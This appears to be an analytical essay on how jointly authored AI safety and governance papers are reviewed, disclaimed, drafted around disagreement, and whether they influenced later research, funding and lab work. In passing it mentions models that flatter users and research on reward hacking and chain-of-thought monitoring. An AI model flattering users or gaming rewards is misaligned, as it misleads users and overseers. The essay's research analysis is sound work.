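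DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. A person close to the company told the newspaper that DeepMind does not block papers on security flaws and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem.

A six-month embargo at one lab could delay a joint paper for everyone. But Korbak and colleagues published their paper, which had 11 DeepMind authors, in July 2025, three months after the newspaper's report. Either DeepMind did not consider the paper strategic or its review went faster than the report suggests. A position paper based on published research gives a competitor little to copy, which may make it easier to approve than new results about Gemini.

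The complaints about OpenAI concerned research on jobs and the economy. Economist Tom Cunningham left the company in September 2025 and wrote in a parting message, reported by WIRED in December, that his team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocacy arm. WIRED's sources said the company had become more reluctant to publish findings about harm to the economy.

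OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting the technology into the world. A spokesperson said that the economics team did rigorous work and that its scope had grown since OpenAI hired a chief economist. Kwon's argument is a good reason to build solutions, but it doesn't justify publishing less. The allegations against both companies are weaker evidence than the Google case because they rest largely on unnamed sources, while people on both sides of the Google case spoke on the record.

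### What the notes disclaim

In a personal-capacity statement, authors say they speak for themselves and not for their employers. A non-endorsement note means a listed author may disagree with parts of the text. A paper can have either, both or neither.

| Paper | Note | Employer's agreement | Authors' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | None on the title page or in the acknowledgements | Not mentioned | Not disclaimed |
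| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Inclusion as an author "does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report" | Not mentioned in the note | Disclaimed, except for the five corresponding authors |
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | None | Not mentioned | Not disclaimed |
| Sharkey and colleagues, January 2025 | The perspectives do not necessarily reflect those of "any individual author" or their institutions | Disclaimed | Disclaimed for everyone |
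| Korbak and colleagues, July 2025 | The paper gives "the views of the individual authors", not necessarily those of their institutions | Disclaimed | Affirmed |
| Singapore AISI, July 2026 | Contributors' views are "in their individual capacities", not necessarily those of their organizations | Disclaimed | Unclear |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | The authors wrote in a personal capacity | Disclaimed | Not disclaimed |

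The 2020 note departs furthest from the usual definition of authorship. Most medical journals require every author to approve the final version and accept responsibility for the work. Brundage and colleagues required only a substantive contribution, which could mean reviewing a single section. Two of the five corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, but the note does not separate their views from the company's.

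Korbak and colleagues did nearly the opposite, with a statement that commits all 41 authors to the paper's views and excludes only their institutions. The four "expert endorsers" support the paper but did not write it, while some people who helped write the 2020 report did not endorse all of it.

The Singapore note is harder to interpret because the report does not attribute views to individual contributors. Readers can infer very little about what an Alibaba employee thinks from that employee's name on the list.

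Amodei and colleagues used a more informative method for a few points. They attributed opinions to "some of the authors", such as the view that it helps to think about unfamiliar data by asking what would have happened in a slightly different world. Readers can then see which opinions not every author may share. This works well with six authors but would be tedious with 59.

Outside organizations, such as Apollo Research and the Singapore government, organized all four papers that carry an employer disclaimer. Lab employees led the other three, and Google or DeepMind publicized two of them. A company that promotes its own staff's paper has less reason to distance itself from it. But the four papers with disclaimers are also the most recent, written when the labs were richer and faced more lawsuits and regulators, so these seven cases cannot show which explanation matters more.

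A missing disclaimer does not mean that a company agreed with a paper. Jack Clark's name appeared on the 2023 paper without one, but this did not commit Anthropic to the paper's advice. A company may also have been involved in a paper that carries a disclaimer, because an employee who writes in a personal capacity still has to keep the employer's secrets and may still need permission to publish. Readers cannot tell from any of the notes whether an employer reviewed the text.

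### Choosing an affiliation

Authors can also distance a company from a paper by omitting it from their listed affiliations. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, appeared under xAI in the Singapore Consensus of May 2025. Korbak and colleagues listed him under the Center that July, and Singapore AISI did the same in 2026. Meta's Dawn Song likewise appears only under Berkeley on the intelligence explosion paper.

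Footnotes can show that a person did the work before or after working for a particular employer, as they do for Jeff Wu on the interpretability review and Jasmine Wang on the 2020 report. This helps readers work out which company could have reviewed a contribution. Anthropic, for example, had no say over what Wu wrote before he joined, but it may have had a say over whether his name appeared beside the company's.

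### Freedom for staff or credit for companies

The notes may let employees say more than their companies would, and Song's case supports this reading. Chan and colleagues recommend a "speed limit" on the growth of AI capabilities and international agreements to pace progress. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination that same month, so Meta could hardly have signed the paper as a company. Meta also gets little credit from the paper, since the author list doesn't mention it.

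Other executives' positions differed less from company policy. Jack Clark put his name to the speed limit, but Anthropic's chief executive had already asked for permission to discuss joint limits with competitors. Jakub Pachocki's paper cited the break-in at Hugging Face as a warning, but OpenAI had already published its own account of it. On some points, the Frontier Model Forum, which several of the monitorability paper's authors' employers fund, later asked for more than the paper had.

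The other reading is that companies gain credit without making a commitment. Press coverage makes this easier, because a footnote saying that the authors wrote in a personal capacity does little for readers who only see the news. Olson introduced the September paper as a warning from leading researchers and policy experts, "including at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft", and identified some authors by their job titles, but did not mention that they wrote in a personal capacity. Stan mentioned it in one short sentence after naming the authors and their employers.

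OpenAI's release of Astra also partly fits this reading. Pachocki and Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, had both signed the monitorability paper, but their signatures did not commit OpenAI to anything. However, the note mattered less here than the mildness of the paper's recommendations, because OpenAI could have endorsed all of them as a company and still released Astra.

The notes are most valuable to employees who disagree with their company or are too junior to influence it. They mean less when the signers set their company's research policy. Pachocki's personal opinion about how OpenAI should do research, for example, is hard to separate from OpenAI's own. When executives sign, a commitment would require a separate company statement of what the company will do and by when.

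### What approval hides

Published criticism shows that a lab allows some criticism, but readers can't tell from it how much the lab blocks. Suppose a lab's staff draft ten papers, five of which criticize the company, and reviewers approve all five uncritical papers but only two of the critical ones. Readers see seven papers, two of them critical, just as they would if the staff had written only those seven and reviewers had approved them all.

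Joint papers can make this worse, because several companies may each ask for changes. If five labs review a sensitive sentence and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting, the chance that none objects is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A lab that objects may instead refuse to let its employee sign, which leaves the criticism in the paper but removes a name from the author list. Readers of "Stochastic Parrots" learned that names were missing, which is unusual.

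Even when authors explain an omission, readers cannot be sure the explanation is complete. Korbak and colleagues, for example, gave a plausible safety argument for not recommending that companies show users a model's reasoning. That position also suited some of their employers commercially, though there is no evidence that any employer influenced it. The authors may also have avoided some subjects unasked because they expected their employers to object, and even a lab's own files would contain no record of this.

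Former employees can fill some of the gaps, but they have not always been free to speak. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had co-written the 2023 evaluation paper while at OpenAI, refused to sign. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company released former employees from the agreements. California's 2025 AI law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or within the company, but it does not give them the right to publish papers about those risks.

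Medical journals ask authors to state what role a study's sponsor had in the work, including in writing the report and deciding to publish it. Authors at AI labs could likewise state whether their employers reviewed the paper, asked for changes or refused to let anyone sign. Readers would then know if a company had removed something, though not what it was.

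## Whether joint authorship shows agreement

Even if no employer interferes, co-authors still have to settle on one text. On one view, that text shows real common ground. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete for customers, academics build careers on finding mistakes, and companies and campaigners want different things from governments. If people like these all sign a claim, they have accepted it despite having reasons to object, so it deserves more weight than one company's statement.

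On the opposing view, a joint paper contains only the wording nobody refused to sign. Suppose 24 authors are discussing whether governments should license AI developers, and any of them can veto a sentence. If 23 want licenses now and one objects, they will write that governments might consider licensing. They will write the same sentence if all 24 think the idea merely deserves study, so readers can't tell which group wrote it.

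Both views can be partly right. If every author has a veto, each accepts at least what the paper says, though some may want it to say more. A note that authorship does not imply endorsement weakens this inference. The first view also assumes that the authors were likely to disagree beforehand, but convenors often invite people they already know.

### Four ways to draft around a disagreement

Authors can narrow a paper's scope to exclude a subject they disagree on, but they may also narrow it for other reasons. The organizers of the 2020 report limited it to verifiable claims partly because they lacked the expertise to cover more.

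Joint agendas can also list items without ranking them. A researcher can therefore sign one that includes her own subject even if she thinks another item is a waste of money. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) looked at several well-known overviews of safety research, including the first Singapore Consensus, and found that none explicitly ranked its research directions.

Hedged verbs also let researchers who disagree sign the same paper. Almost anyone can accept that a company "should consider" something, as in the monitorability paper's recommendation that developers consider their test results.

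Disagreement is hardest to notice when a paper leaves out the disputed point, because readers have to know what the authors could have written. Authors can instead acknowledge the dispute. In a proposal for regulating advanced AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described how to measure the risks and how best to respond to them as "matters of considerable uncertainty and disagreement", and made reducing that disagreement a main task for regulators.

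### Twenty-four authors on regulation

All four techniques appear in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere. The others included academics, think-tank researchers and two people from a law firm. Markus Anderljung of GovAI and the economist Anton Korinek were the corresponding authors.

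The organizers held a workshop on a draft. Writing, editing, research, detailed feedback and taking part in the workshop could all make someone an author. But the organizers thanked 34 other people for feedback or input, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and Helen Toner. Readers can't tell whether those people contributed less than the authors or preferred not to sign.

Anderljung and his co-authors wrote about "frontier" models, meaning highly capable, general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They argued that such models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread quickly. In early 2023, for example, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted copies on several websites.

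The authors proposed three building blocks for regulation:

- *Safety standards.* Governments would support a process in which AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives write the standards and keep them up to date. The standards could later become law.
- *Visibility.* Regulators would learn what developers are doing through disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
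- *Compliance.* Options range from voluntary certification to a regulator with the power to fine companies or keep them out of the market, and finally to licenses.

The paper states firmly that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough and that government intervention "will be needed". It is much more tentative about what form intervention should take, and a footnote leaves open which agency should be in charge. This difference is useful evidence, because coauthors who hedge one claim but not another probably agree more on the unhedged one.

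### Licensing, in the paper and outside it

Under the licensing system the authors describe, a developer would need government permission to release a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine, and would have to show that it met safety standards. They also argue that a license for release alone might not be enough, because thieves could steal a model before its release and a company could do harm with a model it used only internally. A second license might cover development, much as American rules require a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft.

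*Frontier AI Regulation* makes this case but doesn't recommend adopting either license. It calls licensing "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where other approaches appear inadequate, and warns that licensing could be too heavy a burden for 2023 systems. GovAI's summary of the paper is just as cautious, saying that the right rules "may even include licensing requirements".

At least two of the six lead authors went further in their own writing. In the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, Jess Whittlestone wrote that, in her personal view, some form of licensing for frontier development "will likely be needed". She also took seriously the criticism that licenses would protect the leading companies from competition, and wanted competition rules and legal liability alongside licensing. Anderljung wrote in an online discussion that something like licensing or advance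 approval would be necessary, ideally for decisions to train particularly risky models as well as decisions to release them.

He was replying to a critic who had praised the 2023 evaluation paper without reservation but found this one unambitious. The critic objected that it suggested licensing only halfheartedly, did not explain when a developer should stop a training run, and toned down its authors' worries about catastrophe. Libertarian writers, by contrast, attacked licensing as too much regulation.

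Anderljung conceded that having many co-authors on a contentious subject often weakens the recommendations, but thought the breadth of the coalition was worth it. He added that loud calls from industry for burdensome rules can backfire, because people suspect ulterior motives. Another author, Justin Bullock, accepted that the proposals weren't ambitious. He said the aim had been to find points of agreement, and thought it significant that such a varied group had agreed on the recommendations.

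But Bullock's last claim is hard to check because, according to the paper's own note, authorship "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper", and the authors' organizations don't necessarily endorse it either. The note should have allowed a bolder text, since authors could sign without accepting every sentence, but Anderljung's reply suggests that the drafters looked for common ground anyway. The paper is therefore as cautious as a consensus document but lacks the main benefit of one, since readers can't tell whether everyone agreed.

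The authors disclosed one disagreement. Some preferred to define frontier AI by whether a developer was trying to create new and broad abilities, so that regulators would not first have to judge whether a model might be dangerous. This disagreement appears in a section on "uncertainties", which the authors say also covers points they disagreed on. For the other entries, such as how soon dangerous abilities might arise, readers can't tell which authors were unsure and which were sure of opposite answers.

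### Asking people one at a time

A survey can record disagreement because respondents don't have to agree on shared wording. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), published two months before the regulation paper, reported how experts rated 50 things labs might do. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. O'Brien and colleagues later asked experts to rate areas of technical research.

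| | Schuett and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 26 April to 8 May 2023 | 21 December 2024 to 4 March 2025 |
| Replies | 51 of 92 people invited (55%) | 53 of 515 people invited (10%) |
| Question | Should labs adopt each of 50 practices? | How important and how tractable is each of 105 research areas? |
| Scale | −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) | 1 to 5 |
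| Highest score | Assessing risks before release, average 1.9 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow, 21.25 out of 25 |
| Most disputed | Not releasing models much more capable than any existing ones, 16.2% opposed | Building verifiable and robust AI architectures |

Schuett and colleagues found that, on average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice and fewer than 5% disagreed. Even the least popular practice, telling other labs before releasing a powerful model, had a slightly positive average score of 0.4. The response rate was high enough to make the strongest results fairly secure for the whole group invited. For instance, about 50 of the 51 respondents wanted outside audits of models, so even if all 41 people who didn't reply were opposed, 54% of those invited would still be in favor.

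The sample was less independent than it looks. Researchers at GovAI chose whom to invite, and two of them, Schuett and Anderljung, also co-wrote the regulation paper. Seven of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named also co-wrote it. High agreement within this group is weak evidence of what experts outside it think.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements' abstract wording also raised agreement, and call this "a feature, not a bug" because later work could supply the details. One statement said labs should "strongly consider" releasing powerful models only through a controlled online interface. It scored 1.2, and they think it might have scored even lower with the usual plain "should". Surveys can therefore contain hedged wording too, but respondents can reject a hedged statement without leaving the project.

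### Where the respondents split

Lab employees supported the practices more strongly overall, with an average of 1.54 compared with 1.36 for people from civil society and 1.16 for academics. But they were less supportive than academics of notifying a government before releasing a powerful model (0.5 compared with 1.5), and more supportive of letting rival labs examine a model before release (1.2 compared with 0.3). Only 25 respondents worked at labs and 13 at universities, and no difference on any individual statement was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, though, lab employees preferred checks by rival labs to notifying a government, and a paper signed by both lab employees and academics would be unlikely to reveal that.

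The survey also shows that an unranked list can hide opposition. Of the 50 practices, avoiding large jumps in capability drew the most opposition, at 16.2%, though that was apparently only six of 37 people. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* listed this practice among examples of stricter standards for frontier models. The paper cited the survey's high scores in support of several other practices, but not the opposition to this one.

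O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to choose their own fields and rate the areas within them for importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and tractability meant that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's score, out of 25, was its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating.

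The resulting ranking is much more specific than a consensus report, but it rests on very few people. Only three rated the importance of the top area. Monitoring AI agents came fourth with 19.7, but that result is probably more reliable because nine people rated it and largely agreed. Respondents may also have favored their own specialties. The survey dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings, including every area under privacy, fairness and ethics, so their absence doesn't mean experts thought them unimportant.

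Experts largely agreed that validating and applying interpretability methods was worthwhile, but they split sharply over "feature and circuit analysis", the attempt to identify a network's concepts and mechanisms. Seven people rated its importance, with an average of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. Only two combinations of whole-number scores fit these figures: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. Either way, four or five people considered the work important, two or three did not, and nobody gave it a 3.

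The survey closed in early March 2025, shortly before DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams publicly took different directions. The open-problems review, published while the survey was running, was compatible with both. The survey's seven ratings show a split that the review's author list could not show, though they are too few to establish how the whole field was divided.

Neither survey could replace a joint paper, because ratings don't include arguments. Schuett and colleagues did not ask people why they agreed or disagreed, and a policymaker can't write a rule from an average rating of 1.3. Authors could combine the two methods by anonymously rating each recommendation in their own paper and publishing the results. For 24 authors, the results would fit in a small table, which would show whether one author or 12 opposed licensing.

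### A joint paper against the usual framing

Agreement among a paper's authors also doesn't show that they chose the right subject. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, May 2026) argued that research on making AI do what people want had concentrated too much on preventing harm. Seven of its 16 authors were at Google DeepMind, one was at OpenAI and one was at Anthropic. Most of the rest worked at universities, including Oxford and Stanford.

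Researchers who propose "positive alignment" call the usual approach "negative alignment" and cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example. They compare it to psychology before the field began to study well-being as well as mental illness. A model can refuse every dangerous request and still flatter its users, give quick answers that teach them nothing, or keep them talking for no good reason. Positive alignment would mean building systems that remain safe and also help people flourish.

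They say that safety work has problems that "cannot be fixed through further refinement of the approach". One is that training on people's preferences rewards what users like, which may not be good for them. Another is that "safety" already contains unacknowledged moral choices. For example, a model that refuses to help build a bomb may help run a factory farm more efficiently, though people disagree about whether that is harmful. A third is that lists of forbidden behavior get harder to complete as AI systems act more independently.

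But Laukkonen and colleagues describe their agenda as complementary to safety research, which they credit with raising the rate at which models refuse harmful requests from almost zero to over 97%. This makes the paper easier to sign for someone who works on preventing catastrophes. Its second author, Sébastien Krier of DeepMind, was also a named respondent to the 2023 survey. A respondent could support the safety practices listed in the survey and still think the list left out something important.

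Laukkonen and colleagues handle their hardest question, what makes a life good, much as a consensus report would. They include four answers that philosophers have given, which are happiness, satisfied desires, certain goods such as friendship, and the exercise of virtue. They decline to choose among them on principle, because an AI system that imposed one idea of the good life would be paternalistic, and they want users and communities to decide for themselves. But the theories conflict. If a user asks for flattery and enjoys it, a system designed to satisfy desires should probably provide it, while one designed to cultivate virtue should not. Researchers who disagree about that case can still all sign the definition.

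### Four checks for a reader

The first sign of agreement to look for is a ranking, because coauthors who say what to do first, or what to stop funding, have had to agree on some priorities. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives a limited ranking by separating a minimum set of standards from stricter ones that might be needed later, but it does not rank the standards within either group.

Acknowledging a proposal's drawbacks is another good sign of agreement, though it matters who would bear them. Anderljung and his co-authors acknowledge that regulation could slow innovation, concentrate power in the licensed companies and be open to abuse by governments. Newcomers would bear part of the first two drawbacks, and the second could benefit some of the authors' employers. The authors ask more of those employers when they write that a developer should not release a model whose severe risks it can't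 reduce, and should consider deleting it.

A joint paper is also better evidence of agreement if its authors ask their own employers for something new. By the spring of 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already working on tests for dangerous capabilities, so a recommendation to run them required fairly little change. Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence that any lab had an internal audit team independent of its senior managers. Internal audits would have been one of the larger changes, but the regulation paper mentions them in its softest wording, as something from which labs "could take inspiration".

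Finally, readers can compare the paper with what its authors said and did later. Whittlestone and Anderljung wanted more than the joint text but didn't contradict it. Miles Brundage, another author, left OpenAI and founded an organization to promote outside audits, which is better evidence than his authorship that he meant the paper's advice on external scrutiny. A later reversal is harder to interpret, because people change their minds for good reasons, as DeepMind's interpretability researchers did after their experiments failed. A company's failure to follow a paper is weak evidence that an employee who signed it was insincere, unless she could have made the company follow it.

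## How far the papers changed later research

A research agenda is meant to change what people other than its authors work on. The quickest check is to count citations, and by that measure "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did extremely well. Google Scholar has counted at least 3,661 citations of it, according to an undated reading. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives the average AI safety article 28 citations and the average AI article 16. (ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory, is a data project at Georgetown's CSET.)

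Citations are weak evidence of influence, though. A researcher who spends three years on side effects because of the paper may cite it once, and so may someone who just needs a reference for the claim that AI can cause accidents. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite it as one of 11 well-known papers they used as starting points for part of their literature search, which is evidence that it is well known but not that it changed anyone's research.

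Work from well-known institutions also attracts more citations because of their fame. In ETO's *AI safety* data for 2019 to 2024, articles with a Microsoft author averaged 99.7 citations, while those with an IBM author averaged 45. Carnegie Mellon's articles averaged 90.3 and the Technical University of Munich's averaged 27.5. Some of these gaps may reflect quality, but readers also notice work from famous institutions, and the 2016 paper came from four of them.

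A paper may also record work that was already under way. Amodei and colleagues surveyed 170 earlier papers, by Raji and Dobbe's count. Researchers who continued one of those lines of work and cited the new agenda would probably have continued without it.

### Four tests of influence

Uptake requires only that later work match what a paper asked for. Four questions help show whether the paper had anything to do with it:

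- Was the work absent before the paper?
- Does later work take its question or method from the paper?
- Did people other than the authors take it up?
- Did anyone change funding, hiring or policy because of it?

None of the four is decisive alone, because several people may have the same new idea at once, and a funder may name a paper to justify a decision it has already made. If a paper does well on all four, there is a strong case that it changed later research.

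Reinforcement learning from human feedback mattered far more than penalties for side effects, but the penalties are better evidence of the influence of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety." Christiano, one of the paper's authors, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Krakovna's and Turner's teams, which worked on the penalties, included none of the paper's authors.

### Who put money behind the lists

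Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship paid PhD students a stipend of $40,000 a year, plus tuition and $10,000 for research expenses. On its page for applicants, Open Philanthropy listed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as a source of research directions and gave sample topics that included distributional shift, safety during exploration and scalable supervision. This gave students choosing a thesis topic a financial reason to look at the paper.

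But Open Philanthropy gathered those topics partly from its technical advisors, who included four of the paper's authors. Those four could have recommended the same topics without writing the paper.

A 2017 grant shows how hard it is to separate a paper's influence from that of ideas researchers already shared. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* describes $1,337,600 over four years for work on subjects such as adversarial attacks and models that know what they don't know. These subjects partly overlap with the list in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but the grant page doesn't mention the paper. Two technical advisors reviewed the proposal, and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper, had been Liang's doctoral student, so the ideas could have reached the grant in several ways without anyone reading the paper.

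Steinhardt, one of the 2016 authors, also helped set a funder's questions directly. He wrote the detailed description of the direction on measuring reward hacking and other risks in Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*.

In a 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences asks when a model's written reasoning is informative enough to trust for monitoring. It cites "Korbak et al., 2025", apparently the July chain-of-thought paper. Grants range from under $1 million to over $5 million. However, this is one reference in a long agenda, and the funder might have included such a prominent subject without the paper.

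Schmidt Sciences' separate interpretability call does not appear to name the review that the organization had funded in 2025. According to *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*, the call excludes work on training sparse autoencoders unless it tests their effect on monitoring or steering. Schmidt Sciences also wants tools that outperform methods with no access to a model's weights. Sharkey and colleagues had recommended practical tests of this kind, but DeepMind's negative results are at least as likely to explain the exclusion.

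Benchmarks also provide some evidence of the 2016 paper's influence. On the day it came out, OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) reported that people were already building some of the problems into OpenAI Gym, the company's toolkit for testing reinforcement learning. Since that work had begun by publication day, it can hardly have been a response to the published paper, though it may have been a response to a draft. DeepMind's gridworlds are better evidence, because none of the paper's authors worked at DeepMind.

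### Verdicts on the seven cases

The confidence levels in the table are about the verdict, so "low" means that new evidence could easily change it.

| Paper | Work absent before? | Question or method taken from it? | Taken up by others? | Funding, hiring or policy changed? | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Mostly not | Yes, especially for side effects | Yes | A PhD fellowship named it | Gave researchers a shared vocabulary and some of them a topic | Medium |
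| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Mostly not | Yes, for audits | Little shown | Its lead author co-founded AVERI | Some influence on auditing, mainly through its authors | Medium |
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | No, ARC had run such tests | Probably, at DeepMind | Yes, often alongside the authors | Company policies match it, but the cause is unclear | Helped make existing ideas into a common plan | Low |
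| Sharkey and colleagues, 2025 | No | Not shown | Not shown | Its funder later made a narrower call, with no visible link | Little influence shown so far | Low |
| Singapore AISI, 2025 and 2026 | No, it drew on existing agendas | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Little shown for the first edition; the second is too recent to judge | Low |
| Korbak and colleagues, 2025 | Partly; shared measures were lacking | Yes, DeepMind's measure cites it | Yes, the Frontier Model Forum | A Schmidt Sciences call apparently cites it | Early influence on measurement; too recent to judge whether it will last | Medium |
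| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | No | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too recent to judge | None yet |

A paper whose influence is "not shown" may still have changed later research. A doctoral student may have chosen a topic after reading the Singapore Consensus and never mentioned it to anyone, and influence of that kind rarely leaves a record. Influence is also harder to show for recent papers, since a research project can easily take two years from idea to publication.

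The appendix of the 2020 report recommended the scheme of claims, arguments and evidence, so later work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) is another way to check the report's influence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies in this area. Few appeared before 2020, and the number grew modestly from 2021 to 2023 and sharply from 2024. If the report had prompted this work, more of the growth would probably have come soon after it. The timing better matches the period when companies were adopting safety policies, though the report may have helped a few researchers find an old engineering method.

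### The growth of the field

AI safety research has grown so fast since 2016 that almost any agenda would seem to have been followed by a boom. The Emerging Technology Observatory estimates that about 45,000 safety articles were published from 2018 to 2023, with annual output growing 312%, though safety was still about 2% of AI research. A language model classified papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) by title and abstract, and labelled 0.3% of them as safety papers in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026.

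The growth probably began too early for the 2016 paper to have started it. In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic found a significant rise in research from 2015, the year of the Puerto Rico conference and the Future of Life Institute's first grants. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say growth increased from 2016 and assume that the spread of deep learning caused part of it. That seems right, since more people study a technology's failures once others start using it.

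All of these numbers depend on what counts as safety. ETO wrote its own definition because the field has no authoritative one. That definition is broad and includes many articles by people who may never have heard of the seven papers. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* instead relied on groups of publications linked by citations. This method can exaggerate an agenda's importance, because papers that cite it for background may end up in the same group.

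Data on individual subjects are more useful. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted their papers into eight types of risk. The largest groups concerned noisy or unusual data and a lack of monitoring. The second smallest concerned changing distributions, which are close to one of the 2016 problems. They also note that technical difficulties in reinforcement learning were the main motivation for early work on safer learning agents. Engineers therefore had reasons to study exploration even without a safety agenda.

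The labs' own publications are a closer test of the seven papers' influence, because lab staff helped write those papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorizes 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% |
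| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Seven other subjects, including multi-agent safety | 11 | 14% |

The first row includes scalable oversight, one of the 2016 paper's topics, but this may not show that the paper influenced later research. Delaney and colleagues used the paper as one of their sources when choosing categories, so some resemblance was expected. They also point out that human feedback makes products more useful, which gave companies a commercial reason to study it. Side effects and safe exploration have no category of their own.

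The second row matches the paper less closely. Amodei and colleagues mentioned transparency (understanding what complicated systems are doing) only as a related topic, not as one of their five problems, but it became the labs' second-largest safety subject. Chris Olah, a co-author, was already working on it and continued at each lab he joined.

### Authors who took their ideas with them

Olah's case supports the view that much of the joint papers' apparent influence came from what their authors did outside the papers. Researchers spread ideas by changing employers, hiring people, advising funders and running teams. Later work may resemble a joint paper because the same people were behind both, and they would have promoted its ideas without it.

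Much of the record fits this account. Jade Leung and Paul Christiano brought model testing to government institutes, and Miles Brundage built an organization focused on audits. Steinhardt and John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2016 list, helped Hendrycks and colleagues update it. An OpenAI team that included Amodei produced a 2019 benchmark for safe exploration, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list among their examples of influential work.

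This explanation is incomplete, because the papers also had some influence of their own. Raji and Dobbe, who worked at a university institute, called the 2016 scheme "commonly cited" and organized a critique around it, though they disagreed with much of it. The Frontier Model Forum based advice for whole companies on a paper by 41 individuals, and that advice would have been harder to write without an existing text.

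Both explanations can also apply at once. An author who wants to start a team can use the paper to show a manager that respected people at other labs consider the problem important, which helps her get the team that does the later research. Mobility is probably the better explanation for most of what followed the 2020 and 2023 papers, while the 2016 and chain-of-thought papers seem to have had more direct influence.

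### A study that could tell them apart

Researchers could test whether a paper or its authors had more influence by comparing the problems it lists with similar ones it omits, and institutions that employed an author with ones that did not. Faster growth in work on the listed problems, even at institutions without an author, would suggest that the paper mattered. If the authors mattered more, research should grow wherever they work, including on problems the paper doesn't list.

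The table shows what the second result might look like, using invented numbers for the increase in papers per year at an average institution.

| | No author there | An author there |
|---|---|---|
| Problem on the list | 6 | 18 |
| Similar problem off the list | 4 | 15 |

Where no author is present, there are 6 papers on listed problems and 4 on unlisted ones. Where an author is present, there are 18 and 15. Being listed therefore adds 2 or 3 papers, while having an author present adds 11 or 12. With these numbers, the authors' presence would explain far more of the difference in paper counts than the list would.

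Choosing the comparison problems is the hard part. Amodei and colleagues picked problems that were ready for experiments, and research on such problems might have grown faster even without a paper. Each listed problem therefore needs a comparison problem with a similar number of earlier papers, similar growth before 2016 and similar value to companies. Transparency, which the paper mentioned in passing, is one candidate. Multi-agent safety, the study of risks from AI systems interacting with each other, is another, but only for the early years, because by 2020 it had its own agendas, including two that the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* cites.

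The 2016 paper helped make "scalable oversight" a standard term, so a keyword search would show a jump even if researchers had only relabeled existing work. People who don't know which problems the paper listed should therefore classify later papers by content. They could also separate citations for a question or method from citations for background only.

Another approach is to compare research at two labs when an author moves between them. If work on a problem falls at the lab the author leaves and rises at the one they join, the paper is unlikely to be the main cause, since researchers at both labs can read it. A few moves are weak evidence, however, because authors often leave with colleagues or join labs that already planned to do the work. Five problems are also too few for reliable statistics, so the study would have to combine several agendas.

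Organizers could make it much easier to measure the influence of future papers. Suppose the organizers of a third Singapore Consensus had 20 borderline topics and room for ten. They could choose the ten at random, publish the choice, and count the work on all 20 a few years later. Apart from chance, the two groups would differ only in whether they were on the list. Contributors whose topics were left out might object, but organizers who believe that such lists guide research have good reason to test that belief.
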